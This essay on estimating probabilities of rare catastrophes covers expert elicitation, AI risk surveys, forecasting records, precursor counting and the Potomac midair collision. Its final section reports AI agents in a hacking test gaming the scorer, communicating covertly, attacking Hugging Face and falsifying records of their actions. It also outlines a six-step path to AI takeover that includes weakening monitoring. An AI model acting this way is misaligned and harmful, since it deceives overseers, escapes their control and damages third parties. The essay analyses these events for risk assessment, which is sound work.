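The arithmetic mean is more than eight times the geometric mean, although both are calculated from the same answers. About 77% of the arithmetic mean comes from the one expert who said 20%. The geometric mean is more sensitive to very low answers, and a single answer of zero would make it zero. The median is unaffected by how far the extreme answers are from the rest, which is an advantage if those experts are careless and a drawback if one of them knows something the others don't.

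The best choice of mean depends on why the experts disagree. If one of the five understands the problem correctly and nobody can tell which, the arithmetic mean is right, because each figure has a one-in-five chance of being the true one. If all five are reading the same evidence with some error, and are as likely to be ten times too high as ten times too low, the geometric mean is better because those errors cancel. Organisers rarely know which case applies to their panel.

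The choice can also change the likelihood rating. On the calendar scale in the FAA's Order 8040.4C, 5.2% a year is about once in 19 years, or "Extremely Remote", and 0.63% is about once in 158 years, or "Improbable". The median, once in 100 years, is exactly on the boundary between the two.

### Testing the experts first

Roger Cooke, a mathematician who worked at Delft University of Technology, proposed giving more weight to experts who do well on a test. In his classical model, set out in *Experts in Uncertainty* (1991), experts answer the questions of interest along with test questions from their field, whose answers the organisers know and the experts do not. For each quantity, an expert gives three numbers, which the true value has a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of falling below.

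With these answers we can check calibration, the match between stated probabilities and how often the events happen. With 20 test questions, a well-calibrated expert should see about one true value fall below the lowest number, nine in each of the two middle ranges, and one above the highest. If an expert's counts are instead 4, 6, 6 and 4, eight true values fell outside the expert's ranges when only about two should have, so the ranges are much too narrow. Cooke's calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by luck. It is about 0.006 for this expert and 1 for an expert with counts of 1, 9, 9 and 1.

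Scoring calibration alone would reward experts who give uselessly wide ranges, so Cooke also scores how informative the ranges are. An expert's weight is the calibration score multiplied by the information score, or zero if calibration is below a cutoff. If expert A scores 0.5 for calibration and 1.0 for information, and expert B scores 0.6 and 0.5, their weights are 0.5 and 0.3, so A counts for 62.5% of the result and B for 37.5%. The expert who scored 0.006 would probably get zero weight.

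Critics objected that such weights could fit the test questions and fail on others. In 2017 Abigail Colson and Cooke tested this on 33 studies, setting the weights with some of the test questions and checking them on the rest. The weighted combinations did better than equal weights in most studies. About seven in ten of the 320 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, which is a strong reason not to rely on any one expert's confidence.

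To apply the model to AI catastrophes, organisers need test questions that are similar enough to the real one. They could ask about next year's cybercrime losses or benchmark scores, whose answers will become known. But people who predict those well may not be good at predicting catastrophes, and the evidence so far, from forecasting tournaments, is discouraging.

### What reactor studies showed

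Nuclear engineers faced the same lack of accidents to count. The *Reactor Safety Study*, which the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published in 1975, used fault trees to estimate how often a reactor core would melt, and relied on engineers' judgement where failure data were thin. Its central estimate was about one core melt in 20,000 years of reactor operation. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis could not tell whether the study's probabilities were too high or too low, but concluded that the study had greatly understated their uncertainty.

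In March 1979 part of the core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. American commercial reactors had run for fewer than 500 reactor-years, so the central estimate implied at most about a 2.5% chance of a core melt in that time. One accident cannot establish the true rate, but it is more consistent with the review group's complaint than with the study's narrow range.

The Commission later adopted a more formal procedure. For its 1990 study of five American plants, it trained the experts in stating probabilities, interviewed them individually, recorded their reasons and gave their answers equal weight. Structured elicitation could still produce conflicting results. In the 1980s, the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory and the Electric Power Research Institute separately elicited estimates of earthquake hazard at nuclear sites in the central and eastern United States. Their medians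 were fairly close, but Livermore's means were much higher, largely because one of its experts on ground shaking gave far higher estimates than the others. A committee that reviewed the two studies in 1997 attributed the differences more to procedure than to seismology.

Reactor experts had some advantages over AI experts. Pumps and valves have failure records, laboratories can test how hot fuel behaves, and a plant stays much the same for decades. Reactor experts used judgement to fill gaps between measurements, whereas estimates of AI catastrophe rest mostly on judgement.

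### Three studies of AI risk

Three recent studies used panels large enough to show how much informed people disagree.

LEAP is the broadest of these surveys. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes its 339 experts, who include highly cited AI scientists, economists, staff of frontier AI companies and policy specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute also surveys members of the public and "superforecasters", people who ranked among the most accurate in earlier forecasting contests. Wave 9, on major risks, ran from 19 May to 10 June 2026. The Institute reports medians. For some questions, it asked for separate estimates under slow AI progress, where AI is only a capable assistant by 2030, and under rapid progress, where AI matches or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical work.

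Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), a team led from MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They recruited 272 experts from 37 countries and ran three rounds between September and November 2025, which 214 of the experts completed. For each of 24 kinds of risk, experts who claimed relevant knowledge divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years. Between 34 and 163 experts assessed each risk. The top level, "catastrophic", covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or harm to democracy or privacy on a comparable scale. The researchers report the means of the experts' answers.

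The Forecasting Research Institute's 2025 study, summarised in *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, had a narrower subject, biological risk. The institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how that chance would change if AI models acquired certain abilities.

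| Study | Event | Period | Experts' estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| LEAP Wave 9 | An AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage | To the end of 2050 | 62% |
| LEAP Wave 9 | An AI-related catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | By 2030 | 0.08% with slow AI progress, 1% with rapid |
| LEAP Wave 9 | The same | By 2100 | 2% with slow AI progress, 10% with rapid |
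| MIT Delphi study | Catastrophic harm from AI with dangerous capabilities | Five years to 2030 | 21.5% |
| Biological risk study | A human-caused epidemic that kills more than 100,000 people | 2028 | 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI matches a top team of virologists on a laboratory troubleshooting test |

In the LEAP survey, superforecasters gave the 50-death event a 70% chance, higher than the experts did, and the public gave it 35%. Respondents thought the most likely causes were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, or cyberattacks. Participants in the Delphi study gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing catastrophic harm if governments and companies carried on as usual. With "pragmatic mitigations", five risks stayed above 10% and all 24 stayed above 5%. The estimate for dangerous capabilities fell from 21.5% to about 12%.

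The percentages are not directly comparable because the event definitions are very different. Ten percent of humanity is about 800 million people, 800 times the death toll that counts as catastrophic in the Delphi study. But the definitions don't explain all of the difference between the estimates. LEAP's experts gave a 50% chance that the 50-death event, if it ever happens, will happen by 2035, and a 25% chance that it will happen by 2031. If the 25% also assumes that the event happens at some point, the chance by 2031 is about 16%. The Delphi panel gave 21.5% to a single kind of risk over about the same period, even though its $100 billion threshold is the same and its death threshold is 20,000 times higher.

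The Delphi estimates may be higher for several reasons. LEAP's question covered a single event, whereas the Delphi experts could also count harm to democracy and damage that builds up over five years. The Delphi results are means, which a few very high answers raise much more than they would a median. The panel's members may also have been more worried than most. Some nominated themselves, each rated only the areas they work on, and Saeri and colleagues accept that both could raise the estimates.

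The money threshold is especially questionable. GovAI's report equates $100 billion with about 12,000 deaths, so a Delphi expert could rate a financial loss "catastrophic" when it is about 80 times less severe than the million deaths at the same level. The scale also has no level for losses between $10 billion, where "severe" ends, and $100 billion, where "catastrophic" starts.

The 24 risk estimates also can't be added together. For 18 catastrophes with a 10% chance each, the chance of at least one would be 85% if they were independent, but only 10% if all 18 described the same event. Saeri and colleagues did not ask for the joint probability and warn that the outcomes are probably correlated. They describe their figures as expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. Yet they also argue that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be "intolerable" under many risk management frameworks,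 a conclusion that depends on the 10% being roughly right.

The biological risk study is more useful to a safety manager because it links the estimate to things that can be observed or changed. The median expert's figure rose from 0.3% to 1.25% when the experts assumed that AI would enable half of non-experts to make influenza virus. It fell back to 0.4% when they also assumed that AI companies had safeguards against users who try to trick their models and that companies selling synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. The experts' ranking of the safeguards might be right even if their absolute figures are wrong by a large factor.

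### How earlier forecasts turned out

Researchers can now score some forecasts about AI. In the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, 169 specialists and superforecasters answered 172 questions, of which 38 had been resolved when the organisers scored them. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, both groups underestimated AI progress. An AI system performed at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. Superforecasters had put the chance of this happening by 2025 at 2.3%, and specialists at 8.6%. Across that contest and three benchmarks, superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and specialists 24.6%.

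A later group forecast AI test results more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* scores the end-of-2025 forecasts of 421 people, most of whom were early in their AI careers and expected very fast progress.

| Question | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on FrontierMath, a set of hard mathematics problems | 40% | 40.7% |
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks | 88% | 80.9% |
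| Best score on Cybench, a set of hacking tasks | 62% | 82% |
| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Will OpenAI raise its chemical, biological and nuclear risk level from medium to high? | 30% | Yes |
| Americans who name technology as the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

The largest errors were about effects outside the laboratory. Forecasters who predicted the mathematics scores almost exactly were off by nearly half on revenue and thought it unlikely that OpenAI would raise its biological risk level. Most experts in the biological risk study thought that AI would not match the top virologists until after 2030, but the Forecasting Research Institute and the biosecurity group SecureBio found that OpenAI's o3 model had done so by April 2025. The experts had associated that level of ability with a fivefold increase in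 risk.

LEAP's panelists have revised their views in the same direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that by the spring of 2026 they expected AI to have a larger impact than they had nine months earlier. Any estimate from the panel therefore needs a date.

These results are evidence about forecasts of capability, and a catastrophe requires much more than capability. Somebody has to misuse the model or lose control of it, the safeguards have to fail, and the harm has to spread. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' scores on the resolved questions from the 2022 tournament with their estimates of long-term risks and found correlations close to zero. Accurate forecasters were about as worried as inaccurate ones, so the scores could not be used to decide whose estimate of catastrophe deserved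 more trust.

Part of the reason is that the resolved questions favoured cautious forecasts. Many were about unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that moved slowly, so individual participants did no better than a simple rule that predicts no change. That rule fails when an unlikely event happens or a quantity moves quickly. The median forecast was considerably more accurate than the typical individual's, but taking the median removes only errors that differ from person to person. If nearly everyone underestimates the pace of progress, the median will be too low as well.

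### The objection to subjective probabilities

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* that probabilities of human extinction from AI are too unreliable to guide policy. Their doubts about reference classes apply here too, but they are concerned with legitimacy as well as accuracy. A government that limits what people may do, for example by restricting the release of AI models, should be able to explain why to the people affected. If the explanation is a probability, the forecaster should be able to justify it.

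Similar past cases can justify a forecast, as can a reliable model like the one for asteroid impacts, but Narayanan and Kapoor think that extinction from AI has neither. The remaining justification is the forecaster's record of good predictions, but they argue that forecasting skill is specific to a subject. A superb record on elections would not be a good reason to believe someone's prediction that aliens will land within a year.

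Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that no realistic track record could reveal whether a forecaster overstates the chance of rare events such as catastrophes. Suppose two forecasters both know the true probability of every event. The first always states it. The second does the same but never goes below 1%, and so overstates a one-in-a-million risk ten-thousandfold. The second would still look very well calibrated, because the errors affect only rare events and scoring rules barely penalize them. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that the first had the better score under one common rule, and about a trillion under another.

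They also think the errors are mostly overestimates. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. One popular scoring rule infinitely penalizes a forecaster who gives 0% to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has a reason to choose the higher end of the range. Once a tournament publishes its medians, later forecasters may adjust them slightly and report the result as their own view.

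The spread of estimates supports the criticism that they rest on little evidence. In the 2022 tournament, the median estimate of extinction from AI by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. A later Forecasting Research Institute project brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptics' 0.12%. With a gap that wide, neither figure is reliable enough to use as a measurement.

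One reply is that the same uncertainty applies to the risks of restricting AI. Narayanan and Kapoor hold that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, and a reader of their article pointed out that this too is a claim about a risk they consider unknowable. They answer that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict freedom. That is a defensible political principle, but it is the reverse of aviation's, which requires a manufacturer to show that an aircraft is safe before it can carry paying passengers.

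A second reply is that decisions made without explicit estimates usually rest on implicit ones. A government that ignores a risk or bans a model is acting on an assumption about the size of the risk, and nobody can check that assumption. Ezra Karger of the Forecasting Research Institute, in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, compares risk forecasts with the surveys of economists that have tracked expectations of inflation and growth since the 1960s. On this view, the forecasts are valuable because asking the same questions repeatedly shows how opinion changes as evidence arrives.

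The results since 2022 also weaken part of the objection. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend trusting superforecasters over AI experts, if one trusts either. On the resolved questions, the two groups were about equally accurate overall, but the superforecasters were less accurate on AI. They also predicted too little change, whereas a community prone to alarm would predict too much. But the questions were about capabilities, and someone could underestimate what AI can do and still overestimate the chance that it will end in disaster.

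Narayanan and Kapoor do accept forecasts of milestones, such as benchmark scores and economic effects, because forecasters can build up a track record on them. LEAP's 50-death event falls between a milestone and a catastrophe. The experts' answers imply a chance of about 31% by 2035, and one outcome will be weak evidence of whether that was right. Several dozen questions about events of similar size, covering different kinds of harm and shorter periods, would provide stronger evidence. Such a record would improve estimates of accidents with tens or hundreds of deaths. It would not show how to extrapolate from those estimates to an event with a million deaths, because forecasters face the same calibration problem with any event too rare to have happened.

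### Belief and plausibility

Andrew Lohn accepts much of this objection but thinks the fault is partly in asking for a single probability. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), written for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, distinguishes randomness, which is not knowing which face of a die will come up, from ignorance, which is not knowing what is on the faces. ("P(doom)" is slang for a person's estimate of the probability of an AI apocalypse.)

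Lohn gives the example of a die with only three faces visible, one with a star and two blank. Extrapolating from the visible faces would put the probability of a star at 1/3, but the evidence guarantees a star on only one face in six and rules it out on only two. Lohn calls the strength of the evidence for an outcome Belief, which here is 1/6. Plausibility is what remains after removing the evidence against the outcome, which here is 4/6. The three hidden faces account for the gap between them.

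An expert can express a judgement about the likelihood of an AI catastrophe with three numbers that add up to one: certainty that it will happen (C), certainty that it will not (N), and ignorance (I). Belief is C, Plausibility is C + I, and the probability is C / (C + N). Experts who give the same probability can therefore differ widely in how much ignorance they report.

| C | N | I | Probability | Belief | Plausibility |
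|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0 | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.996 | 25% | 0.1% | 99.7% |

Two experts can both put the probability of an event at 25% on very different evidence. The first has enough evidence to be sure of the odds. The second knows almost nothing, and the 25% comes from the ratio between two small amounts of evidence. A policymaker might want safeguards in the first case and research in the second, but a survey that asked only for a probability would record both as 25%.

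The same method can show where two groups disagree. Lohn takes a worried group at 25% and a sceptical one at 0.1%, figures close to those from the project with 22 participants. Both groups could have the same Belief in catastrophe, 0.05%. The sceptics would then have strong evidence against it (N = 0.4995), while the worried group would have almost none (N = 0.0015) and would admit far more ignorance. Their disagreement would be about how much anyone knows of the case against catastrophe. This is only a possibility, because nobody asked the participants for their Belief or N values.

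Combining several experts' estimates is harder than representing one expert's. Suppose two experts put the probability of a catastrophe at 15% and 20%. If the remaining 85% and 80% represent ignorance, neither expert has evidence against a catastrophe, so the combined Belief is 1 − (0.85 × 0.80) = 32% and the Plausibility is 100%. If the experts instead assign the remainders to "no catastrophe", multiplying their figures gives 0.15 × 0.20 = 0.03 for agreement on catastrophe and 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 for agreement on none. The remaining 0.29 is conflict between them.

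Two standard rules treat the conflict differently. Dempster's rule discards it and rescales the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 0.03 / 0.71, or 4.2%. Yager's rule counts it as ignorance, which gives a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%. The same two statements can therefore yield a Belief from 3% to 32%, depending on what the experts meant and which rule the analyst chose.

Treating two experts who said 15% and 20% as independent sources gives a combined figure of 4.2%, which is lower than either estimate because each expert is assumed to have found separate evidence against a catastrophe. Experts on AI risk have mostly read the same papers, so counting them as independent would exaggerate what they know. For experts who share their evidence, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, a relative of the geometric mean. A single-probability version of it would put these two at about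 17%.

Belief and Plausibility would also fit awkwardly into a risk matrix. The second expert in the table has a Belief of 0.1% and a Plausibility of 99.7%, so the panel would have to choose which one determines the row. An authority that acts only on positive evidence of danger would use Belief, and would nearly always approve a new technology with little evidence either way. An authority that wants positive evidence of safety would use Plausibility, and would nearly always refuse it.

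Lohn acknowledges that the different rules can give strange results, and that experts may be worse at stating Belief and Plausibility than probabilities, which they have more practice stating. Under the proposal, policymakers would still ask for a probability, but would also ask how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will happen and how strong the evidence is that it will not.

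## Near misses and smaller incidents as a substitute

Catastrophes are too rare for anyone to build up a forecasting record on them, but lesser events that could lead to one may be common enough to count. A precursor is a lesser event on the same causal path as an accident, stopped before the accident happened. An analyst who counts precursors can estimate an accident rate in two steps:

accident rate = precursor rate × chance that a precursor becomes an accident

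The airport with the worn stop line logged four crossings in a year with 200,000 take-offs and landings, or one in 50,000. If one crossing in 1,000 ended in a collision, the collision rate would be one in 50 million, or about one every 250 years at that airport. Collisions would be too rare there to measure their rate directly, but the airport can count crossings every year.

The method works only under three conditions.

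1. The precursor and the accident share a causal path. Runway crossings are informative about runway collisions but not about engine fires.
2. The records are nearly complete. If staff log half the crossings, the estimate is half what it should be, and the error is worse if the crossings they miss are the most dangerous ones.
3. Someone can estimate the conversion chance, meaning the chance that a precursor becomes an accident, from something other than the missing accidents.

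Precursor counts can't tighten the limit on an accident rate without independent evidence of how often precursors lead to accidents. Suppose an airport has recorded k precursors and no accidents in n flights. By the rule of three, the chance that a precursor becomes an accident is below about 3/k with 95% confidence, so the accident rate is below about k/n × 3/k = 3/n. Applying the rule directly to the n accident-free flights gives the same limit. To improve on it, the analyst needs to know something about what stands between a precursor and an accident, such as how often the remaining safeguards fail.

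### Scoring a near miss by its barriers

The FAA accepts precursors as evidence when the worst effect of a hazard has rarely or never occurred. If the hazard has led to runway incursions or to aircraft passing too close to each other, and an accident was narrowly avoided, Order 8040.4C lets a team use those events to predict effects at every level of severity. The order gives no formula for the chance that such an event becomes an accident, so the team has to find one.

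Many airlines use event risk classification, a method developed around 2008 by a group of aviation safety specialists called Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS). In ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), the assessor answers two questions about an event that has already happened. If it had escalated into an accident, what would have been the most credible outcome? How effective were the remaining barriers between the event and that outcome? The answers determine which of 13 scores the event receives.

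| Most credible outcome | Remaining barriers effective | Limited | Minimal | Not effective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic accident | 50 | 102 | 502 | 2,500 |
| Major accident | 10 | 21 | 101 | 500 |
| Minor injuries or damage | 2 | 4 | 20 | 100 |
| No accident | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

If two airliners lose their required separation, the credible outcome is a collision, so the event belongs in the top row even if nobody was hurt. It scores 50 if the controller noticed early and the cockpit warning systems were still in reserve, and 2,500 if the aircraft missed each other by luck. ICAO considers this method less subjective than rating likelihood because the assessor judges the safeguards on a particular day instead of guessing how often something will happen.

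An airline can add up the scores to see whether its operation is becoming riskier, but the scores are weights that organisations may change. A total of 2,500 does not correspond to any number of crashes per million flights. ICAO notes that the method applies only to past events, needs a model of the barriers in the operation, and assumes that accidents unfold as a simple chain. Nobody has reviewed it since 2010, and its developers did not design it for other industries.

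### The nuclear industry's conversion chances

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission goes further and calculates the chance that an event reported by a plant would have led to core damage. It set up its Accident Sequence Precursor programme in 1979, after the review group under Harold Lewis had recommended paying more attention to operating experience. Analysts enter each event into a fault-tree model of the plant to calculate this chance. An event counts as a precursor if the chance is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in 1,000.

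For example, suppose one of a plant's two emergency generators is out of action for a week. The plant loses its outside power supply about once in 25 years, so the chance of losing it that week is about 1 in 1,300. The other generator fails to start one time in 50, and one time in ten the crew cannot restore power before the core overheats. The chance of core damage is then 1/1,300 × 1/50 × 1/10, or 1 in 650,000, so the week counts as a precursor. Adding these chances for every event in the fleet and dividing by the years of reactor operation gives an estimated rate of core damage.

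The first large application of this method gave a rate well above the later record. In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christopher Kukielka used reports from 1969 to 1979 to estimate between one core-damage accident in 590 reactor-years and one in 220, at least 30 times the central estimate in the *Reactor Safety Study*. American reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core melt, when even the lower rate would imply about seven. The estimate may have been too high, or the changes regulators required after Three Mile Island may have made the plants safer. The number of core melts alone is not enough to separate these explanations.

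The Three Mile Island accident had a close precursor. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators, misled by their instruments, cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was at low power, and the crew found the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer urged the company to send operators new instructions, but it had not done so by March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island and the crew took more than two hours to find it.

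### Heinrich's ratio

If small and large accidents occurred in a fixed ratio, analysts could estimate the number of large ones from the number of small ones, without calculating the chance that a small one becomes a large one. Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed such a ratio in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), with 29 minor-injury accidents and 300 no-injury accidents for every accident with a major injury. Frank Bird later analysed about 1.75 million accident reports and arrived at a ratio of 1 serious injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 cases of property damage and 600 near misses. Many companies concluded that cutting minor accidents would cut fatal ones in proportion.

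Fred Manuele, a safety engineer who reviewed Heinrich's work, could not find the original records and argued that severe injuries often have different causes from minor ones. The hazards that cut fingers and twist ankles in a workshop are usually not the ones that cause explosions. BP's refinery at Texas City had low rates of personal injury before an explosion killed 15 people there in March 2005. An independent panel led by James Baker, a former US secretary of state, found that BP had mistakenly treated its injury rates as a measure of how safely it ran the refining process.

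Some evidence supports a weaker version of the idea. Patrick Yorio and Susan Moore studied more than 25,000 American mining establishments and reported in 2018 that sites with more of the less serious injuries were more likely to have a death later. Linda Bellamy's 2015 analysis of Dutch workplace accidents found that the ratio of small accidents to large ones differed by type of hazard. Falls from a height kill a larger share of their victims than cuts from hand tools. Small accidents can therefore be useful evidence about large ones from the same hazard, but the ratio has to come from data on that hazard.

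### The Potomac collision

Reagan National Airport in Washington had plenty of data on one hazard, helicopters flying close to airliners. Route 4, a helicopter route, ran along the bank of the Potomac River opposite the airport, beneath the path of airliners landing on runway 33. Helicopters were supposed to fly no higher than 200 feet. According to the NTSB's *Deconflict Airplane and Helicopter Traffic* (2025), a helicopter at 200 feet directly over the bank would be about 75 feet below an airliner on the normal descent path, and closer if it strayed over the water.

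Reagan National Airport handled 944,179 commercial take-offs and landings between October 2021 and December 2024. The NTSB's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives the number of times an airliner and a helicopter came within certain distances of each other.

| Distance between airliner and helicopter | Events | Share of operations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 nautical mile sideways and 400 feet vertically | 15,214 | 1.6% | 1 in 62 |
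| Under 600 feet sideways and 400 feet vertically | 210 | 0.022% | 1 in 4,500 |
| Under 1,500 feet sideways and 200 feet vertically | 85 | 0.009% | 1 in 11,100 |

(The NTSB gives 0.004% for the last row, but 85 divided by 944,179 is 0.009%.) All 85 of the closest encounters involved arriving aircraft. About half of all operations are landings, so the rate per landing was about 1 in 5,600.

On the evening of 29 January 2025, an airliner from Wichita with 64 people on board was approaching runway 1 when the controller asked its crew to switch to runway 33. An Army Black Hawk with a crew of three was flying south along the river. The controller told the helicopter crew about the airliner, and they replied that they had it in sight and would keep clear by eye. About 20 seconds before the collision, the controller told the helicopter crew to pass behind the airliner, but a transmission from the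 helicopter blocked part of the instruction. The aircraft collided at about 278 feet, and all 67 people died.

The radar data could have been used to estimate this risk beforehand. The count of 85 very close encounters has a 95% interval of about 68 to 105, so their rate was known to within about a quarter. But none of the 85 ended in a collision, so the rule of three gives only a 95% upper limit, about 3.5%, on the chance that such an encounter does. At the airport's level of traffic, a 3.5% chance would mean almost one collision a year.

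Geometry can narrow this range. The airliner's wings span about 76 feet and the Black Hawk's rotor about 54 feet, so the two aircraft touch if their centres pass within about 65 feet sideways and 21 feet vertically. If the aircraft in the 85 encounters were spread evenly over the space that defines them, the share that would collide is

65/1,500 × 21/200 = 0.0046, or about 1 in 220

At 26 such encounters a year, this implies about one collision every eight years. The rate is probably too high, because aircraft do not fill a rectangle and pilots often see each other and turn away. If pilots avoided nine out of ten of these collisions, there would be one about every 84 years. In the Air Traffic Organization's bands, the first rate is "Remote" and the second "Extremely Remote", and both are far above the lowest band. Heinrich's ratio, by contrast, would imply about 50 major accidents from the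 15,214 wider encounters.

### Why nobody acted on the Washington data

Jennifer Homendy, the NTSB's chairwoman, reported in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that no organisation both had all the relevant information and used it.

| Organisation | What it had | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| FAA Air Traffic Organization | Radar tracks, automated risk reports, controllers' reports | It did not use the radar data to track close encounters or flights above the height limit |
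| PSA Airlines, which operated the flight | Its pilots' reports and cockpit warnings | It had no access to the radar data on close encounters |
| US Army | Its own near-miss reports, none from near the airport | It did not monitor its helicopters' flight data for safety or ask for the FAA's data |
| Controllers at the airport | Daily experience of the route | Senior FAA managers did not adopt their proposals to move or remove it |

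FAA software that picked out potentially risky encounters from radar data produced 874 reports for the area around the airport between June 2022 and May 2025. Reviewers classed none as near mid-air collisions. Homendy attributed this to subjective reviews that focused on whether anyone had broken a rule. A pilot who keeps clear of another aircraft by eye may be following the rules while leaving very little margin.

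One widely used measure even made the airport look better than average. Cockpit systems issued commands to climb or descend on 13.9 of every 10,000 flights near the airport, against 21.7 nationally. These systems do not issue such commands to an aircraft descending below 900 feet, because they would produce too many false alarms. The measure therefore left out the last part of the approach, where the collision happened. The airliner's system gave its crew a general traffic warning about 20 seconds before impact but could not issue a command to climb.

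Controllers had recognised the danger from experience. After a near collision between a military helicopter and a regional jet in the same area in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or removing that part of Route 4. They later asked the FAA to show on helicopter charts where the collision risk was high. The FAA refused because its charting rules used the term "hotspot" for ground traffic.

The NTSB's *Midair Collision PSA Airlines Bombardier CRJ700 Airplane and Sikorsky UH-60 Military Helicopter* lists the FAA's failure to evaluate the data and act on recommendations as part of the probable cause. It also recommends an agreed definition of a close encounter and a public database of these encounters. The FAA removed the dangerous part of the helicopter route from its charts in March 2025. The close encounters and the collision shared a causal path, radar recorded nearly all of the encounters,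 and geometry gave a rough chance that one would become a collision, but nobody was responsible for using this information to calculate the risk.

### The intrusion into Hugging Face

The most serious candidate for a precursor in frontier AI so far occurred in July 2026, during an OpenAI test of several models' hacking skills. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a closed environment. Some tasks were impossible by mistake, and many of the agents given them looked for ways to cheat. About 1,200 agents found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models. The main motive seems to have been to learn how OpenAI's software scored the test, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR,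 a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety research group.

Whether the attack was a precursor to a catastrophe depends on what would have had to happen next. Cotra's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* (2026) gives a personal view of how an incident like this one could lead to a loss of human control.

1. Agents set up a hidden, lasting presence inside an AI company's systems.
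2. They weaken the monitoring that could reveal it.
3. They draw newer and more capable models into the group.
4. The company hands more and more of its work to these models.
5. The group gains control of the company's operations and of the AI systems it develops.
6. Governments and armed forces come to depend on those systems, which makes it possible to seize power.

Cotra thinks agents will probably be capable of the first step within six months and says the incident feels "more than 50% of the way" to an AI takeover. That figure is a judgement about distance, based on how much larger, more cooperative and more deceptive the behaviour was than the cheating researchers had seen six months earlier. It is not the probability that such an incident will lead to a takeover. Similarly, a pilot who stops halfway between the painted line and the runway has covered half the distance to a collision,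 but the chance of a collision may still be tiny.

The probabilities of the six steps could be multiplied, as in a nuclear fault tree, but nobody has data for any of them. If each step had an even chance of following from the one before, the conversion chance would be 1 in 64, and if each had a one in ten chance, it would be one in a million. Both assumptions are easy to defend in conversation, but the results differ by a factor of more than 15,000.

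People also disagree about whether the attack was on this path. METR (2026) reported in June that agents facing hard tasks routinely deceived people or overstepped their limits to finish them, but that outside artificial scenarios it knew of none taking egregious actions to gain long-term power. On that view, the agents in July were cheating on a test, and their motive would end with the test. One reader of Cotra's essay suggested that the agents may have communicated and hidden information simply because it helped them complete a task. Cotra would answer that the distinction offers limited comfort, since the agents were researching how to falsify the records of their own actions. They did so to fool the scoring software, but people investigating the incident would read the same records. If ambitious cheating requires the same skills and cooperation as an attempt to gain power, the two follow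 mostly the same path despite their different motives.

AI incidents are recorded less well than aviation incidents. Wijk and colleagues spent six days at OpenAI and analysed about 1,300 transcripts and more than 70,000 messages and files. They had to rely on often unreliable AI agents for much of the reading, and the data was missing some of the activity. About 7% of the transcripts they evaluated had been falsified in places, though only in small ways. Their work did not cover earlier incidents during training or a later compromise of OpenAI's own infrastructure, which sounds closer to the first step on Cotra's path. OpenAI chose to invite the investigators and could remove non-public information from their report. It published its own account the same day, but Forlini (2026) reported in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that the company had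 still not disclosed everything.

Event risk classification also fails to score the attack. The method asks for the most credible outcome, and one assessor might choose stolen data while another chose widespread damage from tampering with models that many organisations download. Assessors also cannot tell whether a safeguard worked or the timing was lucky, because the attack faded on 12 July when the runs of many agents ended, and Wijk and colleagues do not know why so many stopped at once. For a catastrophic outcome, the score would be 50 if a safeguard worked and 2,500 if the timing was lucky.

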